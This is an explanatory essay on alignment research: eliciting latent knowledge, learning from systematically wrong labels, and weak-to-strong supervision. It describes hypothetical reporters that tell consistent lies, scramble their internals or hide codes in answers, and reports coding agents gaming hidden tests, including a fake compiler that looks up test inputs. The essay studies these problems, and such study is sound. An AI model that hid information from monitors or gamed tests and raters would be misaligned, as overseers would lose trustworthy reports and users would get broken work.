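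A reporter could still pass every check by telling one coherent false story about all thousand cases. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also argue that the computation needed to find one may depend mostly on the human model. If so, with a large enough predictor, lying consistently would again take less computation than translating. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might let the translator use much less computation than a consistent liar.

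### Proposals from the prize contest

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals in early 2022 and paid out $274,000. Most of the proposals fell into a few groups, and it found a counterexample to each group.

Several proposals would reward a reporter whose answers are hard to predict, which seems to favour the translator over the simulator. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, the simulator gives the same answer to both, while the translator's answers differ. But a reporter could also vary its answers at random. Suppose a person who sees the video would think there was a 5% chance of a theft. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and report a theft in 5% of such cases, whether or not one had occurred. Its answers would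 be varied and plausible to people, but they would contain no information about the diamond.

Others tried to keep the reporter from modelling humans. The simulator has to contain something like a model of a person, so a second network that could read its activity should be able to use it to predict other human behaviour. Training could penalise the reporter whenever the second network succeeds. The counterexample is a simulator that scrambles its own workings, so that it gives the same answers but the second network can't use what it reads. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but it may still be simpler than the translator. In the last row of the table, scrambling could add up to 820 million bits before the translator became the simpler reporter.

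A more demanding idea was to make the reporter useful to another AI system, such as one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's state from the reporter's answers. Random answers would be little help to a system with limited computing power. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. If the developers allowed only yes-or-no answers, it could hide the code in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that blocked the simple codes, because defeating those proposals required an additional pessimistic assumption that a reporter could easily hide information in plausible answers.

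One family of proposals relied on the order of training. Developers would train a series of ever larger predictors, with a reporter for each, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. A translator is simpler than a simulator when the predictor is small, so training would start with a translator, and each small update might incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulation. Eli Tyre similarly hopes that simple aims formed early can survive later training. The approach could fail if a predictor develops a second way of predicting the world. The predictor may use the new method only a little at first, but the reporter immediately needs a whole new translation for it. Adding a simulator for that part could be simpler, producing a reporter that translates some facts and simulates people's beliefs about others.

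Most of these counterexamples assume that the simulator is much simpler than the translator, so that it stays simpler even with the additions it needs to evade the penalty. They are therefore much weaker near the crossing point, where the two reporters are about equally complex and the added complexity of scrambling or keeping a false story consistent could make the translator the simpler one.

### What follows from a worst case

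Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a case where it would fail. The case must be possible and coherent, but it doesn't have to be likely. They chose this standard because they feared that a method that works for human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another.

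The argument shows that we can't assume the truth will always be simpler to report, however the predictor works inside. It is not a forecast that networks will learn to simulate people, and training on easy questions might work in practice. Even for the worst case, Christiano reportedly gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists.

It also doesn't require a reporter that wants to please anyone. With perfect labels, none of the simulator's training score comes from the evaluator's errors. The simulator answers by applying human concepts to the video and never looks up the relevant facts in the predictor. A reporter that had learned "if the screen shows a diamond, the room contains one" would fail on the fake picture in the same way, and it has no representation of a person. The exploit appears when the search procedure uses the reporter's answers to select plans.

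This differs from John Wentworth's worry about a system that understands its raters and pursues their approval. Giving the reporter the goal of honesty wouldn't help if its answers still came only from the video, because it would honestly report a mistaken conclusion.

The argument is also about reporting, not every kind of task. A program that returns the n-th prime doesn't have to describe its inner workings to anyone, so it needs no translation. A system needs translation when people have to rely on its account of something they can't check themselves.

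### Reading the truth from a network that answers wrongly

Experiments can test the smaller claim that a network represents the truth separately from the answer it gives. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob answers "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The researchers fine-tuned eight models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 fine-tuned models.

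They then trained probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. Each probe acts as a very small reporter. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, since the two are the same on those prompts. Bob's prompts can show which one it tracks, because there the two differ.

Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, where probes trained on Alice's easiest questions had to judge Bob's hardest ones, the best type recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of just under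 0.8.

So the model still represented the correct answer when it gave a wrong one, and a very simple probe could often find it. The truth was also not much harder to extract in Bob's prompts than in Alice's. A probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's own questions scored 0.862 in the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

The results depended on the method and the layer. In later layers, it was harder to predict whether a probe would follow the truth or the output. Two methods that search for truth without labels recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when the researchers fitted them to all the data. Even then, the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", but such methods would be most useful where people can't supply labels.

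These models are an easy case for truthful reporting. They were small and knew nothing about the questions that people didn't know, and the same fine-tuning that taught them Bob's errors also trained them to give Alice's correct answers. Bob's rules are also much simpler than a human evaluator. The fine-tuning changed the models only slightly, which may have left more of their original knowledge intact than long training on flawed ratings would. The experiment supports the idea that translation can be simple for such networks, but it can't show how much more complex translation becomes when a predictor goes beyond human knowledge.

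Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without translating anything. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts whose outputs departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. A developer could use such a warning to distrust an answer without knowing the right one, although an unfamiliar but honest case might also trigger it.

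### Describing a better evaluator

Another proposal from the prize contest was to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still fallible. Developers could label each example with the quality of its evaluator, so that the reporter has to learn how judgements change with quality. But the simplest way to learn this may be to model the process that produced the labels, and such a model could give wrong answers for a level of quality that the process never produces.

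*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) tested a method of this kind. The researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter language model a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The prompt also described the suggestibility, s, of a simulated evaluator, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all.

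| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The false-positive rate measures how often the model accepted wrong sums. The figures for trained models are averages over nine runs. The average for correct descriptions combines six runs that learned to follow the description of the evaluator with three that stayed about as agreeable as the original model.

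The reward helps explain why the other two kinds of training achieved so little. If s is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, its average is 1, so a model without a correct description earns as much on average by agreeing with a wrong answer as by rejecting it, before some adjustments that Harris and colleagues made to the reward. A model with a correct description can tell when honesty earns more.

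Moving to an evaluator with no suggestibility was a small change, because every evaluator with s below 1 had already rewarded the honest answer. The model could succeed with the rule "agree if the evaluator is suggestible, and otherwise do the sum". The three failed runs show that it didn't reliably learn even this rule.

In their other experiment, which required the model to generalize further, Harris and colleagues trained it on political articles written from four slanted points of view, each correctly labeled, and then asked for unbiased writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. None of the training articles were unbiased, but the model had scored 82.0% before this training. The labels may have helped the model recover some of its original ability, rather than reach a standard beyond its evaluators.

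Neither task can show whether a model is a direct translator or a simulator of a very good evaluator. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so the translator and the simulator would give the same answer. To distinguish them, an experiment would need facts that the model has worked out, that even the best of the described evaluators would get wrong, and that the researchers could verify another way.

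## What do networks learn from labels that are systematically wrong?

Researchers can run a simpler test by adding errors to some of the labels for a task whose answers they know. They train a network on these labels and check its answers against the correct ones. If the network repeats the errors, it has learned something about whoever or whatever made them.

Two studies of this kind often come up in arguments about item 20 of Yudkowsky's list, which claims that raters make systematic errors and that the best predictor of their ratings also predicts those errors. One study trained image classifiers in 2017, and the other trained language models in 2023. Both used networks that are now well out of date, so their exact figures matter less than how the results changed with the kind of error.

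### A hundred random labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) gave each training image its correct label once, then added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so out of 101 labels for images of a 3, about 11 would be "3" and each other digit would appear about 10 times. Even with this narrow lead for the correct label, a network recognised 91% of new digits.

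| Images | Network | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ten digits) | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 101-layer residual | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (a large set of photographs) | 18-layer residual | 5 | 70%, counting a hit if the right label is among the top five |

Simpler networks did worse. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy on MNIST at the highest noise level. Networks also needed more correct labels as noise increased. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, but with 50 it needed 10,000.

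Rolnick and colleagues think the networks tolerate random labels because training averages over many examples at once. The effects of random labels roughly cancel out because they push the parameters in different directions, while correct labels all push the same way. Larger batches of examples did make the networks more robust. In a simulation of an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

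Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved how much of this noise a network can tolerate. Suppose there are K classes and all wrong labels are equally likely. With enough data, a network that meets a technical condition still reaches the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below

(K − 1) / K.

With ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels, at which point the correct label is no more common than any particular wrong one. In the noisiest MNIST run, about 89% of the labels were wrong.

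### When a wrong label ties with the right one

Random labels are idiosyncratic errors, so these results don't show what a network does with systematic ones. Rolnick and colleagues also tried biased noise, using MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Without bias, the correct digit gets about 3 of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets about 2. They then made one wrong digit more common until it also got about 3. In separate runs, they favoured the wrong digit that networks confused most often with the correct one, the one they confused least often with it, or a random one.

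In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under unbiased noise until the favoured wrong digit was almost as common a label as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy dropped sharply, from nearly 90% to about 50% according to one reader of the graph.

A tie matters because a classifier answers with the label to which it assigns the highest probability. A well-trained network estimates how often each label goes with similar images. If "1" is slightly more common than "7" as a label for images of a 1, the network answers "1" every time. If the two labels are equally common, it might give either answer. If "7" is more common, it should answer "7" every time, but the experiment did not test any bias beyond the tie. It showed that networks tolerate a bias as long as the correct label remains the most common.

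Another limitation is that the chance of each wrong label depended on the digit but not on the particular image. Raters' errors often depend on the particular case. Suppose 98% of the clips in the robot-hand task show ordinary attempts, which raters judge correctly, and 2% show the hand hovering in front of the ball, which raters nearly always approve. About 98% of the labels are then correct, far more than in any of the noisy MNIST runs. But nearly all the labels on the hovering clips are wrong, so a network that can recognise those clips will learn to approve them.

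One commenter in the debate over these results made a similar point with playing cards. Suppose every card in a deck is marked 0, and someone replaces a third of them with cards marked 1. If the replacements are in random places, the best prediction for each card is still 0, which is right for every card in the original deck. If the same number of replacements are placed at every third position, a good predictor learns to predict 1 there, and is right for only two-thirds of the original deck.

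### The argument over the noise results

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Zack Davis's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, applies the 2017 study to the dispute about raters. The optimist finds it plausible that systematic errors favour gaming the training process. But she asks why biased ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance if networks can learn digits from such noisy labels.

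In the comments, one reader took the biased-noise results as support for item 20, which concerns cases where the label a person would most probably give is wrong. Accuracy collapsed as soon as the noise approached that point. Another reader objected that this conclusion was too strong, because mislabelling a digit in a large minority of cases is already an error that anyone can describe in a sentence. If such errors were as harmful as item 20 suggests, accuracy should have dropped as they became more common, but it hardly changed before the wrong label became as common as the correct one.

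The first reader answered that accuracy is the wrong measure. If 20% of the 1s carry the label "7", a well-trained network should give "7" a probability of about 20% when it sees a 1. The network has learned the error, but accuracy doesn't show this because it counts only the most probable label. A third commenter pointed out that this doesn't explain all the results. If only the top label mattered, accuracy should have stayed flat until a wrong label was as common as the correct one, but in some runs it fell steadily as the noise increased. The commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to learn the correct labels despite the noise, which is consistent with the finding that noisier datasets need more correct labels.

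A network can find the correct answer among a huge number of wrong labels, but only because it predicts the most common label, and in the study the correct label was still the most common. We can't tell from it how many of a human rater's errors are on examples where the wrong label is more common. In RLHF, where people choose between two answers, these are the pairs where they prefer the worse answer more than half the time.

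### A weak supervisor for a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used errors that came from a real evaluator's lack of ability. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems that are better than people at the task, so they had small language models supervise large ones. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for part of a dataset, then have it label the rest.
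2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out what it can do with good supervision. Its performance is the ceiling.

The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. If the student copied the supervisor perfectly, the PGR would be 0.

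In the comments under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, John Wentworth, writing as the pessimist, approved of this design because it checks the student against something better than the labels it learned from. An experiment that uses human ratings for both training and testing can't detect a mistake that all the raters make.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
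| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT responses | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by the smallest margin on the ChatGPT preference task. That task matters most for RLHF because it is the one a reward model performs. Burns and colleagues said they didn't know why students did so much better on the language questions.

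One possible reason is that the large models could already answer many of the language questions. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of these questions as they did after fine-tuning. The student then only had to learn from the labels which question to answer, since it already knew how. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic, because future systems may know things they never saw people write down.

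Another experiment used an image task where the students had never seen a category label before training. AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate, supplied the labels. The students were simple classifiers that used features from two newer networks trained without labels. They reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. Having seen the answers in pretraining can't explain these gains, though learning good features from images still gives a network a head start.

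### How much of the student's error is copied?

Besides accuracy, Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor. A perfect student would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on 60% of the questions. Actual students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have shared some of the supervisors' mistakes.

The change in accuracy during training also suggests that the student copies its supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, ordinary training should lead the student to copy its supervisor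 perfectly, which fits the earlier point that a pattern in the errors becomes worth learning as labels accumulate.

Even so, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that a large pretrained model may have trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data.

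A commenter under Davis's dialogue used these results to estimate how much of a student's error came from copying. The figures are rough readings from the graphs for the language questions: a supervisor with 60% accuracy, and a student that agrees with it on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. The questions have two possible answers, so agreeing with a mistake means making the same one. The student is therefore wrong on

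0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.06 + 0.28 = 34%

of the questions. The commenter counted 28 of those 34 percentage points as copying and concluded that learned errors were already the main thing holding the student back.

Another commenter replied that this assumes the student would have correctly answered every question the supervisor missed if it had trained on correct labels. Some questions are hard for both models. If the supervisor and student are the same size, they will make many of the same mistakes even when both train on correct labels. To measure how much the wrong labels lower the student's accuracy, one needs to know its accuracy when trained on correct labels, which the graph of agreement doesn't show.

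We can use the PGR to check the estimate. In the example, the student is 66% accurate, 6 points better than its supervisor. If we assume a value for the PGR, we can calculate the ceiling, then subtract 66% to get the accuracy lost by training on the supervisor's labels.

| Assumed PGR | Implied ceiling | Points lost to the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 94% | 28 |
| 25% | 84% | 18 |
| 50% | 72% | 6 |

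For copying to account for all 28 points, the student would have to recover only 18% of the gap, slightly below the lowest range Burns and colleagues reported for these tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. At that level, copying would account for 18 points, more than half of the student's errors. At 50%, it would account for a small part of the errors. This is only a rough check, because the numbers come from different graphs and average over many datasets. It suggests that the estimate of 28 is too high, but that copying could still be the main source of error for some pairs of models.

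A further reply was that larger models learn to ignore their supervisor's mistakes, since agreement with those mistakes falls as students grow. Shared difficulty is a problem for this argument too, because a larger student can answer more of the questions its supervisor misses. It would therefore agree with fewer mistakes even if it copied as readily as before. In an invented example, a small student agrees with 70% of the mistakes, while its ceiling model (the same model trained on correct labels) agrees with 60%. A large student agrees with 50%, while its ceiling model agrees with only 20%. Agreement has fallen by 20 points, but the excess due to the labels has tripled, from 10 points to 30. This is why each student's agreement needs to be compared with its ceiling model's agreement on the same mistakes.

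A student model may still represent the correct answer internally when it gives a wrong one. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train simple linear classifiers on the activity in the student's last layer. The classifiers were 72% accurate on the original large model and 78% accurate after it had been fine-tuned on the supervisor's faulty labels, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to read from the student's activity, more so than its outputs suggested. Similarly, Mallen and colleagues trained models to make errors for "Bob", and the middle layers still represented the correct answers.

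### Errors that are easy or hard to simulate

Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes. These experiments, reported in the appendix on error structure, give the most direct evidence on whether a model can learn to predict its evaluator instead of doing the task.

In the first set-up, the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. A language model turned each science question into a long list of numbers. The supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers, but the supervisor saw only the first k numbers and the student could see more. To imitate the supervisor, the student only had to ignore the extra numbers. The supervisor trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

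| Source of the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A supervisor that the student can simulate exactly | Little improvement on the supervisor, and agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Correct labels with random ones reversed, until they are as inaccurate as the supervisor's | Much more accurate than the labels |
| A supervisor that sees 300 numbers, with random errors added to its labels | Accuracy close to that of the 300-number supervisor before the added errors |

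In the mixed condition, the student removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own errors. If reward models behave the same way, they will average out raters' lapses and learn the mistakes that raters share. Even in the first condition, agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large parameters.

In this case, the evaluator's rule is also simpler than the best rule for the task, since it uses fewer numbers. It fits the labels better too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of fit.

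In another experiment, they fine-tuned language models on six versions of each dataset. All six had the same share of wrong labels but differed in which labels were wrong:

| Wrong labels | What a student would need to predict them |
|---|---|
| The weak model's own mistakes | Some knowledge of what a smaller model finds hard |
| A random selection | Nothing would help, except memorising them |
| The longest questions | The question's length |
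| The shortest questions | The question's length |
| Questions on which the ceiling model was least confident | A sense of its own uncertainty |
| Questions that the ceiling model answered correctly and most confidently | A sense of its own confidence |

The students' accuracy varied widely across these versions, although the labels were equally inaccurate. Students trained on labels with the weak model's mistakes often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors on the longest questions much faster. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

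The errors on long questions are close to what item 20 describes. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a student can fit all the labels by answering correctly and then reversing its answer on the longest fifth of the questions. This rule is more complicated than doing the task, because it requires the same skill plus an exception. A student learns the exception anyway because it is easy to learn and, without it, the student's answers would not match any of the wrong labels.

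In the last two versions in the table, the placement of the labelling errors depends on what the student knows. In one, the errors fall on questions the student is unsure about, as they would if the evaluator struggled with the same questions, so the student has little knowledge of its own with which to resist the labels. In the other, the errors fall on questions the student is sure about. They contradict its strongest knowledge, but because they are concentrated there, a student that can tell when it is sure could in principle learn to reverse those answers. Two evaluators with the same overall accuracy could differ in which of these kinds of error they make.

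In the most extreme experiment, every question came with an added sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could then match all the labels by copying one word.

| | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Fine-tuning with the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

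The confidence term, added to the training objective, reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. It had worked well on the original language tasks, partly because it led the student to copy fewer mistakes. Here it mostly failed, though it helped in several tasks.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the students gained almost nothing over their supervisors, although the same kind of models had recovered a fifth of the gap without the extra sentence. A commenter on Davis's dialogue considered this appendix the strongest reason to doubt that the main results are reassuring. Real prompts don't usually contain the rater's verdict, but they may contain strong hints of it. For example, when a user states an opinion and then rates the answer, the policy can easily predict at least part of the rating from that opinion.

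Knowledge of people could have a similar effect. Burns and colleagues note that their students had never been trained to imitate small language models, whereas future systems will have learned from human writing how people think and what they get wrong. Human errors may therefore be easier for future systems to simulate than the small models' errors were for these students. The researchers list this as a major reason their main results could be too optimistic.

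Burns and colleagues tried several general measures against complexity: stronger weight decay, randomly switching off parts of the network in training, and restricting the size of the update. They saw no significant improvement. These were preliminary trials on tasks where the students already imitated poorly, so such measures might do more where imitation is easy. Adding random errors to the labels made the students worse at imitating them, especially early on, but didn't make the students more accurate in the end.

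### Later work on weak supervision

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, got the same basic result when it repeated OpenAI's experiment on 21 sets of language questions, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on 17 of the sets. On the other four, all the models were already nearly perfect.

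Networks have also kept the errors they learned. Shi, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that strong students overfit significantly to their supervisors' wrong labels, and attribute this to the students' strong ability to fit data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's performance and advises against training it too long on weak labels.

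The same paper proves, for one type of prediction task and under certain assumptions, that the student improves on its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree by making new mistakes. In the commenter's example from the language experiments, the student was wrong where its supervisor was right on 6% of all questions.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies a mathematical model in which the weak labels are barely better than random guesses, and finds two phases in the student's behavior. The model makes specific assumptions about the data, so it is better for explaining how learning from very poor labels can work than for predicting what a language model will do with a particular rater's errors.

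None of these results replaces the comparison in the 2023 appendix, which held the number of errors constant and changed only their pattern. Repeating it with current models and mistakes made by human raters would be useful, since current models have probably learned much more about people than GPT-4's base model had. The experiment should also record how often a copy trained on correct labels makes each mistake, so that mistakes on examples that are hard for both model and raters aren't counted as copying.

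### From labelled examples to trained policies

These experiments apply most directly to reward models, which learn from labels in the same way. The low PGR on ChatGPT preferences is a reason not to rely on a reward model to correct its raters' errors.

But a reward model can be just as accurate as another and train a policy differently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer the honest answer to a sloppy one with probability p, a perfectly fitted reward model scores the honest answer higher by

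ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The difference is about 2.9 if p is 95%, and 1.4 if p is 80%. The reward model scores the right answer higher in both cases, so its accuracy is the same. Suppose the starting policy is ten times as likely to write the sloppy answer as the honest one, and the penalty for moving away from that policy has strength β = 1. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the honest answer by p / (1 − p), which is 19 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the honest answer becomes more likely than the sloppy one only in the first. Errors can therefore change which answer the policy usually gives even when they are too rare to change which answer the reward model scores higher.

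Test accuracy is also an average over examples that somebody else chose, while a policy's training concentrates on whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model misjudges only 1% of a policy's answers, but gives those its highest scores. If developers sample 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that they keep a misjudged answer is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Burns and colleagues did not train any policy against their reward models, and they list robustness to such optimization as an open question. A student that recovers most of the performance gap on ordinary test questions might still make many errors that a policy could exploit.

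The supervised experiments may also exaggerate the danger, because the student receives the evaluator's label on every training example, while a policy has to exploit a blind spot by chance before training can reward it. A policy trained against a reward model also doesn't need to learn the raters' errors itself, because the reward model can represent those errors while the policy learns only a habit that scores well, such as writing longer answers.

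These experiments don't measure how much work an exploit saves. In the language tasks, the student gives a yes-or-no answer both when it solves the problem and when it predicts its supervisor's mistake, so the results can't show whether a tailored exploit takes less work to carry out than doing the task honestly.

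## Does greater capability favour exploitation or honest work?

A more capable system can do its task with less effort, but it is also better at finding exploits and predicting its evaluator. Whether greater capability favours honest work or exploitation depends on which becomes easier faster, and on whether developers keep giving the system the same work.

Greater capability can favour honest work, as the hypothetical report with 40 citations shows. A policy that checked only the summary's citations saved 30 points' worth of effort by skipping the other 30, and lost 6 points when the rater found bad ones. Suppose a stronger model can check a citation with a tenth of the effort. Skipping the same 30 citations would then save only 3 points' worth of effort and still lose 6 points, so the honest policy would do better.

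The stronger model may also be better at predicting the rater. But even if it knew exactly which citations the rater would open (3.6 of the 40 on average), it could save only 3.64 points by skipping the others, a tenth of the 36.4 points the weaker model would have saved with the same knowledge.

### Stronger models get harder tasks

This result depends on the task staying the same. But developers use a stronger model for work that weaker ones couldn't do, and evaluators often find that work harder to check. Suppose the stronger model writes about a more technical subject, where checking a source takes it as much effort as it used to. Raters now open each of the 30 citations only 1% of the time. Leaving the sources unchecked saves the model 30 points and loses it 3, so the gain from exploiting rises to 27.

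One commenter in the debate about wrong labels gave the example of a superintelligent programmer whose code people inspect for security flaws. The commenter argued that once the model learns that people miss some flaws, training rewards code whose flaws only a superintelligence could find. But flawless code gets the same score as code with undetectable flaws, so training favours the flawed code only if leaving the flaws in saves effort or improves something that people do notice. Secure code usually takes extra work, so the worry is reasonable, but the size of the incentive depends on that extra work and not on the model's intelligence as such. Honest reporting could also become harder if translating a system's knowledge into human terms takes more work as the system grows.

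*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of stronger models and longer tasks separately. The researchers gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature on its own. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

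Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. But the gap grew with program length, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. A developer who switches to a better model and then asks it for programs ten times as long could easily end up with a larger gap.

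Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole gap as exploitation, but a programmer who honestly builds each feature and can't make them work together would show the same gap. The smaller gaps of stronger models may therefore only reflect greater skill. Some cases were clearly exploitation, though. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table and looked them up, much like the program that memorised prime numbers. That was presumably less work than writing a real compiler.

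Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the effect of difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text-based games and found that most of them exploited loopholes more often as the games got harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower rates of exploitation on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and suggests that the harder problems also made the exploits harder to carry out. Both results make sense if difficulty favours exploitation only when it adds more effort to honest work than to the exploit. Rewriting a test takes the same effort however hard the problem is, but the effort needed to write a wrong program that passes a good set of tests depends on the problem's difficulty.

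### Two learning curves

Another commenter in the same thread argued that the effect of scale depends on two curves, one showing how well models of each size learn the task and the other showing how well they learn the evaluator's errors. Each curve might be S-shaped, but their steep middle parts need not occur at the same model size.

An invented example shows what can happen. Let T be the share of tasks that a model is able to do correctly, and E the share of the evaluator's errors that it has learned to exploit. Suppose a model that exploited all of the errors would spoil 30% of the answers it could otherwise get right:

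true score = T × (1 − 0.3E).

If the evaluator approves the spoiled answers too, it records a score of T.

| Model | T | E | True score | Score the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The medium model improves on the small one because it has learned much more of the task and only a few more of the evaluator's errors. The large model has little left to learn about the task, so its better knowledge of the errors outweighs its greater skill. The true score drops from the medium model to the large one if E is above about 0.36, but the evaluator's score rises steadily from the small model to the large one.

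The order in which models learn the task and the errors also matters. If all three models had already learned 80% of the errors, their true scores would be 0.46, 0.68 and 0.72. Exploitation would then lower every model's true score, but larger models would still do better than smaller ones. Performance can fall with scale only if models learn some errors after they have learned most of the task. This seems more likely for tailored exploits than for padding and other fixed exploits, which a small model can find by chance.

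The commenter thought developers could usually prevent the fall by stopping training early, before a model had learned many errors. This was a guess about typical tasks, and it assumed that raters judge the steps of the work as well as the result and that the model isn't trying to do badly. Developers would need similar tasks with reliable labels to find the stopping point. The weak-to-strong experiments so far fit this hopeful view, since larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But the commenter expected performance to level off, because training would have to stop so soon.

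Rewarding results alone might avoid that limit and look better, but with occasional very bad behaviour. The commenter suggested testing this by training models of several sizes on video games with exploitable bugs, then fine-tuning them on a new game with its own bugs. If exploiting the bugs was the better strategy, the commenter thought true performance in the new game would probably decline as the models got smarter, even with early stopping.

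### Does pretraining help the exploiter or the honest worker?

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone rates their answers. That text contains a great deal about how people judge, what persuades them and what they overlook, and also many examples of people doing the tasks properly. The optimist and the pessimist in Zack Davis's dialogue disagree about which of these two kinds of material matters more.

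The pessimist expects pretraining to make exploitation easier, because a model trained on internet text has already learned a lot about raters and needs to learn very little more to predict their mistakes. He says he has generally heard from people who work with RLHF that larger models do exploit raters' mistakes more. The optimist asks for details, and the reports are hard to assess without them.

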